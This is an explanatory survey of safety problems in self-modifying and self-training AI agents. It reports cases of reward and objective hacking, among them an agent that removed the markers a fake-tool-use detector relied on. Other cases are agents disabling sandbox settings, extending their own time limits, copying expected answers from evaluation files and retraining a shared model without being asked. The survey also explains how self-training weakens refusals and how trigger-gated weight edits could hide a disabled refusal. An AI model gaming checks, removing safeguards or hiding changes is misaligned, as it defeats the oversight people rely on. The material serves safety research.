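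*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes letting an agent reject updates to itself and to any agents descended from it, which removes its reason to avoid making them correctable, and then penalising it for creating uncorrectable ones. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents. For now, the paper suggests approximating that list with one action, training a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. This would miss an agent that starts another one with a shell command, because that involves no training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the problem easier by considering only shutdown requests in specified circumstances, and it sets aside the requirement to preserve shutdown as the system evolves.

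### Why an agent can't prove that its successor is trustworthy

Even an agent that wants a trustworthy successor may be unable to confirm that it has built one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. Suppose that both the agent and its successor use the proof system T, and that each takes an action only if T proves the action safe. The agent can't foresee every action its successor will consider, so it needs a general assurance that, for every action b:

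if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

Let φ stand for "action b is safe". Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. This holds even though the statement seems to express little more than confidence in one's own reasoning.

1. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent in T to "if T proves ψ, then φ". It refers to itself, much as the sentence in Gödel's incompleteness theorem does.
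2. If T proves ψ, it also proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". T can check that it has proved ψ, so it proves φ too. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
3. Combining this with the original supposition, T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ. T can check this as well, and it therefore proves φ.

The argument holds whether or not b is safe. If T could prove the general assurance, it would prove every action safe, including the harmful ones, and its proofs would be useless. The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system if T can prove that system reliable. But that successor would need its own successor to use a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

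The successor may still be trustworthy, and the agent may still be able to prove some things about it, such as that new code gives the same outputs as the old code, only faster. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in this way, and offers two that don't.

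An agent can also avoid Löb's obstacle by reasoning probabilistically, because it can then be confident in its successor without a proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with this observation in *Understanding Trust*, and sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would keep its own properties over time. However, *Tiling Without Omniscience* finds that any error in the agent's knowledge of its successor's choices carries over into the result. The agent would have to learn to predict those choices well, which is hard if the successor is more capable.

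### What Rice's theorem rules out

An outside inspector faces a different limit, given by Rice's theorem. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, such as "never reveals the password", unless all programs have that property or none do. So nobody can build a checker that correctly judges every rewrite an agent might propose.

Rice's theorem leaves room for a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". An update gate could reject every program that gets this result. It would reject some harmless rewrites, but would accept only those it had proved safe. People sometimes read more into the theorem than this. For example, the Effective Altruism Forum post *an analysis of systemic risk and architectural requirements* cites it for the premise that no general static property can guarantee that a self-modifying program avoids prohibited outcomes.

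Designers can also restrict the programs that an agent may write, or run them on a machine with no outside connection. On such a machine, no rewrite of the software could send the password over the internet. Rice's theorem, like Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's theorem on access rights, still allows proofs about particular systems. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. The important practical question is how many useful rewrites a cautious checker would have to reject.

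### Small errors over many rewrites

Everitt and colleagues' reassuring result applies to agents that always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents that choose slightly less well. Let ε be the most expected utility that the agent can lose through imperfect choices, as judged at the start. If it can modify itself, the expected loss from step t onwards can grow as large as

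min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

The second term is the most there is to lose when each step is worth between 0 and 1.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so a disastrous rewrite can look like a small mistake if the damage comes late enough. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at step 1 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, the most the agent can lose.

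Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step. With the same γ, it can lose at most 0.2, measured from any step. The error doesn't compound because the agent never makes a rewrite that looks bad under its slightly wrong utility function.

These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every self-modifying agent will deteriorate this much. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself and that nobody corrects it. Their results support keeping the original version, because whenever it is still within ε of the best choice, going back to it loses at most ε and may gain much more.

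### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent has no explicit utility function and doesn't reliably maximise anything. In many self-evolving systems, the closest equivalent is the evaluator, whose score determines which versions survive. If the evaluator stays fixed, the agent and its update gate together act somewhat like a realistic agent, because each new version is scored by the old standard. They also tend to drop any check that lowers the score. If the agent can rewrite the evaluator and the new one scores the next version, the system becomes hedonistic, because the easiest way to raise the score is to make the evaluator give everything full marks. This is a good reason to put the evaluator out of the agent's reach, as Zhang and colleagues did.

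The assumption that an agent can change anything about itself is too strong for most current systems. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models an agent as a frozen language model surrounded by prompts, tools and code that can change. This better describes agents that reach their model through a company's interface. Such an agent may edit its instructions without predicting how this will affect its later behaviour, which makes it similar to the ignorant agent.

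Löb's obstacle doesn't apply directly when a system approves successors by testing them. But a test on 20 bugs gives little evidence of what the new version will do in situations the test didn't include, which a general proof would have covered. The problem of successors and shutdown also arises for agents without a utility function. If an agent starts a second agent on another server, stopping the first won't stop the second unless someone has set up the shutdown of one to stop the other.

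Imperfect choice is the assumption that most clearly fits language-model agents. The assumption that nobody corrects the agent fits only systems that people leave alone. However, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that self-modification can also make correction less effective. An agent that keeps changing itself to improve its performance may reach a state where limited corrective feedback no longer generalises to new situations. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it is still an open question how requirements such as goal preservation and trust in successors hold up when language-model systems revise their own improvement mechanisms over many successive updates.

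## Agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2025, researchers have had coding agents rewrite their own scaffolds for up to 200 rounds. Some have published the code changes from every round, which lets others trace what happened to a particular check. Most of these systems count a rewrite as an improvement if the new version solves more programming tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from a single coding agent with two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The agent ran on a fixed language model and could edit only the Python code around it. Each iteration had six steps:

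1. **Choose a parent.** A fixed program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and agents with few children, meaning versions already made from them.
2. **Diagnose.** A language model reads the parent's code and its log from a benchmark task, and looks for weaknesses.
3. **Propose.** The model chooses one improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
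4. **Edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
5. **Test.** The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the SWE-bench benchmark, a child that solves over 40 per cent and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
6. **Archive.** The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the program discards it.

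Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from Python projects, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent had given itself a tool that replaces a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file. It had also added a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best.

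Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with one part removed at a time. When the original agent wrote every new version, so the rewriting never benefited from better coding skills, scores rose early and then levelled off. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad rewrite made later improvements harder.

The improvements carried over to another model and another benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which was not used to select it.

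These scores date from 2025 and are no longer high. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a more recent system at 78.3 per cent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. The underlying models have also changed, so better self-rewriting explains only part of the difference. Newer systems also give the agent more evidence for its edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let an agent base an edit on its record across several tasks, or on how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task.

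### How one version escaped its detector

In long conversations, the model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported six passing tests that it had never run. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, writes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such fake logs became part of the agent's context, and the agent later took them as evidence that its code worked.

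Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. They had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever a tool really ran. If the model imitated the log, it would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking function looked for them. They tested each version on three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, a version earned one point if its log had no faked calls, and a second if it also used a tool every time the model was called. The highest possible average was therefore 2.0. They instructed the agent not to change the markers, and it couldn't see the checking functions while modifying itself.

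The run lasted 150 iterations, and one version scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls, which made faked calls easier to detect. They then tried various remedies, such as deleting any text that described a call that had not happened.

Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers and recorded tool calls in a different format. The model could still fake tool use, but the checking function found nothing because it relied on those markers. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

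It isn't clear that the agent meant to defeat the detector. The edit looks like routine tidying, and a comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers". The agent may not have known what the markers were for. But Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking happened more often when the checking functions were visible, which suggests that agents sometimes used what they could see of the test. Either way, the version that broke an explicit instruction got the top score.

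The agent worked in a sandbox with a strict time limit and had no access to the archive, the rule for choosing parents or its model's weights. None of these protections failed, and the agent never altered the checking function. It could still defeat the function because the function relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. A log written by the sandbox would have been harder to tamper with.

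Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated. They are confident their experiments were never unsafe, but say scaled-up versions could be. They noticed the missing markers because the archive keeps every code change for people to read. They warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex to follow, which would weaken human review as a safeguard.

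### Two earlier cases

Language models have removed limits from code they were allowed to edit. The Self-Taught Optimizer, described by Zelikman and colleagues in 2023, is a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs and is then applied to itself. Some of the code the model wrote turned off a setting meant to keep it in a sandbox. The AI Scientist, presented by Sakana AI in 2024, automates machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. When its experiments ran too long, it sometimes edited the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

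Neither system had to break through any protection, since both limits were in code that the model could edit.

### Selection pressure on a check

A limit can also disappear without the agent treating it as an obstacle, because selection favours whichever version scores best. The rule for choosing parents shows how strong this effect can be. In *Hyperagents*, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine with a similar rule, Zhang and colleagues give each archived agent the weight

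w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children it has produced. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to w.

The bug-fixing agent from the first section solves 14 of 20 bugs (0.70) with its deletion check and 17 of 20 (0.85) without it. If the three best scores average 0.80, the original agent's weight is 0.269 × 1/2 ≈ 0.13, because it has one child, the version without the check. That version has no children, and its weight is 0.62. The system is therefore between four and five times as likely to build on the version without the check as on the original.

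The original may still have more descendants, but anyone who takes the best-scoring agent from the final archive will probably get one whose ancestors lost the check.

When a check doesn't affect the score, selecting rewrites by score neither favors nor penalizes it, so its survival is a matter of luck. One version of AIDE², a self-rewriting research agent built by the company Weco AI, acquired a rule to stop it from choosing solutions that had scored well by chance. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, later replayed the rule over their test runs and found that it had never changed a choice. The rule stayed in the code, but a later rewrite could just as easily have removed it without changing the score.

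Selection protects only the behaviors that the tests cover. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any child agent that can't edit code, so every agent in its archive still can. Designers could also have the system discard any child that deletes files without asking. That would preserve the permission check in the situations they test, though perhaps not in others.

Lin and colleagues call the underlying problem "optimizer-optimizee collapse", because the guardrail becomes part of what the agent is optimising. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), written by the developers of one self-rewriting system, similarly warns that the agent may remove safety restrictions from its scaffold. It recommends keeping safeguards outside the scaffold and reviewing the evolved code before use.

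The model writing the edits has also been trained, however, and may decline to remove a safety check. That training probably helps when the check's purpose is obvious, but it helps less when the check looks like clutter, as the markers may have. Even a direct instruction to leave the markers alone was not enough to protect them.

### When the agent can edit its own improvement procedure

In every generation, the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed diagnosis step included an instruction to suggest a general improvement to the agent's coding ability, not a fix for one particular issue or project.

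Gödel Agent, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no such fixed step. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent inspects its algorithm, measures its performance, replaces parts of its code while running, and then calls its decision procedure again. It can also replace that procedure, including any rule in it about which edits are acceptable.

*Hyperagents* combines this idea with the archive. A "meta agent" reads earlier results and rewrites the codebase, including its own code. Its initial instruction is only to modify any part of the code, and later versions may change that instruction too. If the designers added a rule against narrow, test-specific fixes, it would last only as long as each meta agent kept it.

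Zhang and colleagues ran this system for 100 iterations on two kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing the reward function used to train a simulated robot. On held-out tasks, scores rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for predicting acceptance and from 0.060 to 0.372 for designing rewards. Some of the improvement in predicting acceptance came just from learning the required answer format.

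The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Within 50 iterations, the evolved meta agents produced graders that scored 0.630, while the original meta agent's graders scored 0.0. Moving only the meta agent gave almost the same benefit as moving the whole system. Improvements to the meta agent therefore carry over between tasks, and defects could too. A meta agent that had stopped copying permission checks into the agents it writes would also omit those checks when reused for another task.

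In a side experiment, the newest agent could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule began as random choice, but in every run the agents soon wrote rules that balanced choosing high-scoring agents with exploring neglected parts of the archive. The average test score in these runs was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, although these differences were not statistically significant. Control of the rule matters for safety constraints because an agent that can decide which versions have descendants may never again choose a careful version kept in the archive.

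These results don't show runaway self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues say progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent was better at running the improvement loop than the human-designed agent that produced it. After three runs with each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and they called the comparison inconclusive.

### Rewriting an agent that people already use

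*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied self-rewriting to OpenClaw, the framework behind the agent that deleted Yue's email. The system collects conversations in which the agent performed badly and sends them to an outside coding agent, such as Claude Code, which diagnoses the fault, then plans, writes and reviews a fix. Test copies of the new version then repeat the failed tasks. If they do better and the user agrees, a supervising program installs the new version. It restores the old version if the new one fails a set of health checks.

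In a trial on four business-auditing tasks, one rewrite cycle raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.61. Both scores come from the same four tasks that guided the rewrite, so they give little evidence of how the new version would do on other work.

The rewrite gave the agent a new restriction, a check that blocks shell commands bundling several lookups, because the agent had been mixing up the results of such commands. An agent can evidently gain a constraint this way when the constraint improves its score. But the rewrite put this check among those that run before each tool call, which is also a natural place for a permission rule. A later rewrite could remove a permission rule from there.

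User consent is the main safeguard in MOSS, but Cai and colleagues automated it in their trial. In normal use, the user typically consents by telling the agent, which then runs the approval command through its shell. Cai and colleagues describe no separate check that the command came from the user. Without one, the agent can approve its own replacement, so consent fails the test given earlier for a binding constraint.

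The health checks confirm only that the new version is running and responding. Cai and colleagues report no test of whether it still respects its old limits. The new version inherits the user's saved sessions, memory and passwords, so a lost safety check could matter as soon as it starts running.

### What an audit found

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines the published code changes of several systems for "harness tampering", meaning edits that break an obligation of the scaffold, such as recording results accurately, staying within permitted access or running every required test. The auditor was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

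It found at least one such edit in 63.1 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6 per cent of those in *Hyperagents*. The rate was only 18.3 per cent for AFlow, which searches for better workflows in much shorter runs. The edits also tended to last. On average, the best agent at the end of a run still carried 3.5 of them in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in *Hyperagents*. Some edits made in the first ten iterations survived to the end of runs that lasted 80 to 100 iterations.

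The exact rates are doubtful because people checked only a sample of the model's findings. To measure the model's accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted tampering edits in real code changes and matched each with a harmless edit in the same place. The model flagged 74.9 per cent of the tampering edits and 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. If it flagged ordinary harmless edits at the same 6.3 per cent rate, a change containing ten of them would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering.

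A finding also doesn't mean that an agent cheated, because the audit's definitions don't cover an edit's purpose or whether it helped the agent's score. In *Hyperagents*, 59 per cent of the findings concerned evaluation code, but the evaluator that determined the agents' scores was locked. Many of those edits may have changed scoring and tracking code that the agents had written for their own use. The audit is therefore better evidence that questionable edits persist than that agents corrupted their official scores.

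Other cases do involve inflated scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop in which agents could open files from earlier evaluations. Some found the expected answers there and copied them, which gave a score of 100 per cent on 47 contract-analysis cases. With the files and tools removed, the score was 68.1 per cent. In preliminary runs for *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which is mainly about deliberately poisoned benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered hidden tests from a project's version history. An update gate based on such scores will select for agents that are good at finding the answers.

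### Directing self-modification at safety

If agents evolve towards whatever the evaluator rewards, designers could reward safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system could discover better safeguards or become more transparent if its score included those properties. In their own attempt, the version that scored 1.67 reduced faked tool use, but an automatic gate would have selected the version that had removed the markers.

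AIDE² provides more encouraging evidence. Its research agents improve code using a visible score, but the system chooses between versions of the agent by how well their solutions do on hidden data. In an eight-day run it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on writing faster code for graphics processors, a type of task that had not been used for selection. They counted a result as reward hacking if the code ran faster in isolation but not when used to train a real model. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 32 per cent for the last, compared with 39 per cent for the agent that Weco's engineers had built by hand.

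This is a drop from 21 to 12 of only 38 test cases, and the company was testing its own product. Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible. One possible cause is an instruction the system added to its own prompts, reminding the model that hidden data would decide its score.

The choice of score seems to matter a great deal. In an early study included in *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly optimised a piece of code using a score they could see. Between 10 and 100 steps, the share of results that involved reward hacking rose from 26.4 to 57.8 per cent. Those agents were not rewriting themselves, so the comparison with AIDE² is loose, but the result is consistent with the idea that optimising for a visible score encourages cheating and selecting on a hidden one discourages it.

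AIDE² also repaired a fault in its own evaluation. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. Still, the patch means code the agent controlled could affect its score, and a different patch might have raised that score unfairly.

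The good result may not extend to safety checks in general. Cheating on a visible score tends to produce worse results on hidden data, so selecting for good hidden results also selects against cheating, even if nobody intends it. But a rule to ask before deleting files slows the agent down, and a hidden performance test will penalise the delay just as a visible one does. To keep such a rule, designers have to test for it directly or put it where the agent can't edit it. Zhang and colleagues mention a version of the second option, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

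## Agents that retrain and replace models

The agents in the previous section rewrote their tools, prompts and control code, but the language model inside them stayed the same, and so did the refusals stored in its weights. An agent that can retrain its model can lose those refusals as well. A reviewer can find the missing line if an agent deletes a check from its code, but a refusal weakened by training is harder to see because it appears only as slightly different numbers in a large file.

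### Why harmless training data can weaken a refusal

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 US cents and made it comply with almost any harmful instruction. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they didn't need access to the model's weights. Training the two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers also weakened their refusals, though less, and without anyone intending it.

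Fine-tuning changes the weights a little at a time to make the answers in the training data more likely. One step is

M′ = M − η∇L(M)

where M is the model's weights, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the training answers), ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Let R(M) be the average probability that the model refuses a harmful request. For a small step, R changes by about

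−η (∇R · ∇L).

This is zero if the changes that help with the training tasks have no effect on refusals, but nothing in the training makes it zero. A language model uses many of the same weights to write code, recognise a dangerous request and word a refusal. In principle R could rise or fall, but a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has much more room to get worse than to improve.

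A toy model with two numbers shows how a refusal can weaken when no training example touches it. Let a be the model's general readiness to answer, and let h be the amount that a harmful request takes off. The model answers with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where the score s is a for a harmless request and a − h for a harmful one. If a = 4 and h = 8, the model answers 98.2 per cent of harmless requests and 1.8 per cent of harmful ones. Now someone fine-tunes it on helpful answers to harmless requests until a = 7. It answers 99.9 per cent of harmless requests, which is barely an improvement, but it also answers 26.9 per cent of harmful ones. The value of h is still 8, because the data contained no harmful requests that could have changed it. If the data had included some harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers, training would have had to keep a − h low, for instance by raising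 h along with a.

Work by Qi and colleagues in 2024 suggests that refusals can depend on a simple mechanism, even in models with billions of weights. They found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins to help tends to continue. Nearly all ordinary training examples begin with help, so training on them affects the opening words that refusals depend on.

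### Models that set their own training tasks

In these early experiments, people chose the training data. When an agent trains itself, it also produces that data, so developers have a harder time mixing in examples of refusal. Shao and colleagues tested three such systems before and after self-training.

Absolute-Zero trains a model, which need not be part of an agent, without outside data. The model alternates between proposing coding problems and solving them. Its reward for proposing problems depends on how much it can learn from them, and a Python program checks its answers. AgentGen uses a language model to generate simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on recorded attempts at those tasks. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, finds the steps at which its recent attempts failed and generates new tasks around them. These tasks get harder as it improves.

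| System | Starting model | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero | Qwen2.5 Base and Coder models with 7 and 14 billion parameters | HarmBench (400 harmful requests), SALAD-Bench (over 21,000), HEx-PHI (300); for Coder models also RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code) |
| AgentGen | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Agent-SafetyBench (2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments) |
| SEAgent | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | RiOSWorld (risky situations in computer use) |

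Every model trained on data it generated itself (all the Absolute-Zero models and the AgentGen model) became less safe. The testers used no tricks to get around refusals; on HarmBench, for example, they gave the model the harmful request directly. On most of the tests, the model always chose its most likely next word, so random variation between answers doesn't explain the decline.

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero's training themselves on two of the 7-billion-parameter models to see how the decline developed. They trained each model for 200 steps and measured its safety on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe responses fluctuated but drifted downwards, and no single step accounted for the decline.

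An update gate that checks only the latest change can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a gate tests a model every 10 steps and rejects any version whose refusal rate is more than one percentage point below the previous version's. A model that starts at 95 per cent and loses 0.9 points before each test would pass 20 tests in a row and finish at 77 per cent. A gate that applied the same limit to the total drop from the original would reject the model at the second test. Designers also have to decide when to test, and some training has no natural pause for a safety check. When an agent gathers fresh experience for every training step, each step is a complete cycle of acting, scoring and updating, as Jiang (2026) points out in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*.

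SEAgent's results are more worrying because it can act on a computer. Before self-training, it refused openly harmful or biased instructions and avoided dangers such as phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Afterward, it carried out the kinds of instructions it had refused and no longer avoided the phishing sites. It also became less safe in most risk categories on the RiOSWorld benchmark.

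SEAgent had been practising computer tasks, but greater skill can't fully explain its decline in safety, because Shao and colleagues had another model judge how often the agent intended an unsafe action, whether or not it succeeded.

The Absolute-Zero results need some caution. Developers usually release a "Base" model before teaching refusals, so the Base models had fewer trained refusals to lose. HarmBench also counts a muddled answer as safe if it gives no real help, so a model can lose points just by becoming more coherent. This second objection is weaker for the Coder models, because their RedCode-Gen score also fell, and it counted only what the judge considered outright refusals. AgentGen's starting model had already had the usual safety training. Together, the three systems are good evidence that self-training can weaken refusals. But each comparison is between a model and its own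 starting point, so the results don't establish that self-chosen data does more damage than data chosen by people.

In Absolute-Zero, a refusal counts as a wrong answer because the Python program can't give it any credit. Shao and colleagues offer two more general hypotheses for why practice at coding or computer use makes a model more compliant. One is that safety training is shallow, as Qi and colleagues found. The other is that repeated feedback on tasks strengthens a model's tendency to pursue the goal, until it neglects whatever gets in the way. Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the models with extra safety training, but this restored only part of the lost safety.

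### Changing weights without a training set

In Absolute-Zero and SEAgent, a model influences its next version through the tasks and experience it generates, while a fixed training procedure calculates the new weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) distinguishes such methods from its own, SELFWRITE, in which a language model writes a program that changes the weights directly. In the earlier system SEAL, the model writes synthetic data and chooses training settings, but a fixed fine-tuning step applies them, as in Absolute-Zero and SEAgent.

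A reviewer can at least check a training set for confidential data or examples of refusal. If an agent instead uses a program to edit a model's weights directly, the program may be short and readable, but the reviewer can't tell from reading it how the edited model will behave.

Language models have recently begun to edit their own weights successfully. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers had a model do this and also tested it on a damaged copy of itself.

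A direct edit can also change much less of a model's behavior than fine-tuning does. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code added abilities such as multiplication to a small open model. It wrote new components into the existing layers and put each behind a gate that outputs exactly zero unless the input contains a particular trigger. On unrelated text, the changed model computed the same results as the original. The toy model above lost its refusals because training raised *a* for every request, whereas a gated edit would raise *a* only for requests with the trigger.

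That precision would help an agent add a skill, provided that the trigger is narrow and nothing harmful comes with it, but it would also help an agent hide a change. An agent could write a gated exception that switches off a refusal whenever a certain phrase appears. A safety test that didn't contain the phrase would give the same result as before, because the exception wouldn't affect how the model handles those requests.

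Training can also carry the effects of scaffold changes into the model's weights. *Evo²* (2026) describes a system in which a model proposes changes to its own scaffold, the results are used to train the model, and the updated model proposes the next changes. The system did better than earlier self-evolving methods on three coding benchmarks. But if removing a permission check raised the score, as it did for the imaginary bug-fixing agent, the system would train the model to propose that kind of change again. Restoring the old scaffold would bring back the check, but the model would still tend to propose removing it.

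### A maintenance job that changed the model

All these systems were meant to improve a model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, tested whether an agent would retrain a model when nobody had mentioned training.

The experiment used an open-weights model, which anyone can download, run and modify. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same file. Companies that host their own models may well use this setup, since one capable model can do several jobs.

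The application was supposed to translate plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented. For example, a user might ask for a new column containing each rating minus 1.09, and the application would have to return the kelp command for it. Since kelp didn't exist outside the experiment, the model could not have learned it in its original training. The application scored 0 per cent on test queries that the researchers had held back.

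The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment, but they gave the agent the application's code, tools for running tests, training utilities, the model weights and a way to deploy changes. The agent concluded that the shared model was at fault, fine-tuned it and replaced it. It could have tried to fix the problem in the application, perhaps by adding a description of kelp to the prompt. After the replacement, the application ran on the new model, and so would every future copy of the agent.

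Irregular varied the conditions to find out what led agents to do this. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and model weights, and less likely when the researchers provided a clear way to fix the application itself. More capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code repository suggested it.

These differences suggest that the agents were trying to repair a failing application, and that they were more inclined to retrain when retraining was easy and the alternatives were not. The experiment gives no reason to think that they wanted to change themselves. That is reassuring, but it also means that a developer can't prevent the behaviour just by finding an agent with good motives. An easy alternative makes retraining less likely, but the agent can still retrain as long as it has the means.

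### What else the new model learned

Irregular also examined side effects of such updates. In one demonstration, a model lost a learned refusal after an agent retrained it. In another, the updated model absorbed sensitive information and could reproduce it without access to the source. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model.

One would expect the lost refusal from Qi and colleagues' work, but here it affects the agent that caused it and can change how that agent makes later updates. Suppose the original model would have declined to train on customers' private messages. If a repair to the kelp translator removes that refusal, the next copy of the coding agent starts work without it. When that copy gets a complaint about another application, it may use the messages as training data.

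Retraining can also undermine restrictions on access to data. For example, a company might let a coding agent read a folder of support tickets to investigate complaints, but give no access to a public chatbot running on the same model. If the agent includes some of the tickets in the model's training data, the chatbot could then repeat a customer's phone number, even though it still can't open the folder. Deleting the tickets wouldn't remove the number from the model's weights, so the company would have to go back to an earlier model or train again without the tickets.

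These demonstrations show that an agent's update can have such effects, but not how often a routine repair would remove an important refusal or expose private data. That frequency depends on the model, the training data and how long the agent trains the model.

The setting also favoured retraining. The Kelp language was entirely new to the model, so it made sense to train the model on it. Many real faults come from a bad prompt or a bug, which retraining would fix slowly and unreliably. Many agents also run on a model behind another company's interface, where they can't replace the weights that serve other users. The results apply most directly to organisations that host an open model, share it between jobs and give an agent both the tools to retrain it and the access to deploy the result.

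Even with all this access, agents were less reliable at completing the full update than at proposing it. A full update requires suitable data, a working training run and a new model that the server can load, and a mistake at any stage can spoil it. This difficulty gives some protection for now, but it may not last. As a rough illustration, an agent that succeeds at each of four stages 80 per cent of the time finishes 41 per cent of its updates. At 95 per cent per stage, it finishes 81 per cent. Failed attempts can also do harm if the agent deploys a model it has damaged.

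### Training plus deployment

The instruction concerned one application, but the change affected everything that ran on the model. An engineer asked to fix the same application might also have retrained the model, but a careful one would first have asked the people responsible for the other services. One could argue that providing training tools and a deployment path already gives permission to use them. Irregular argues that training and deployment can each be legitimate but together produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised.

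The imaginary agent lost its refusals because it could edit, train and publish. An agent that can only deploy has to choose among models the company has already tested, but one that can also train may give users a model that nobody has tested.

Having one agent both train and release a model also removes the check that somebody else would normally make. If one person trains a model and another releases it, the second can run tests that the first didn't think of. An agent that does both is likely to rely on the test that prompted the work. In the kelp experiment, the complaint was about wrong translations, and a model that refuses nothing could still translate perfectly.

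A reviewer has to test a retrained model's behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the repair, because nobody can tell from the weights which requests the model will now accept. Reading the change, which often works for code, wouldn't be enough. Irregular therefore recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model for a given job and on how the result is evaluated and approved.

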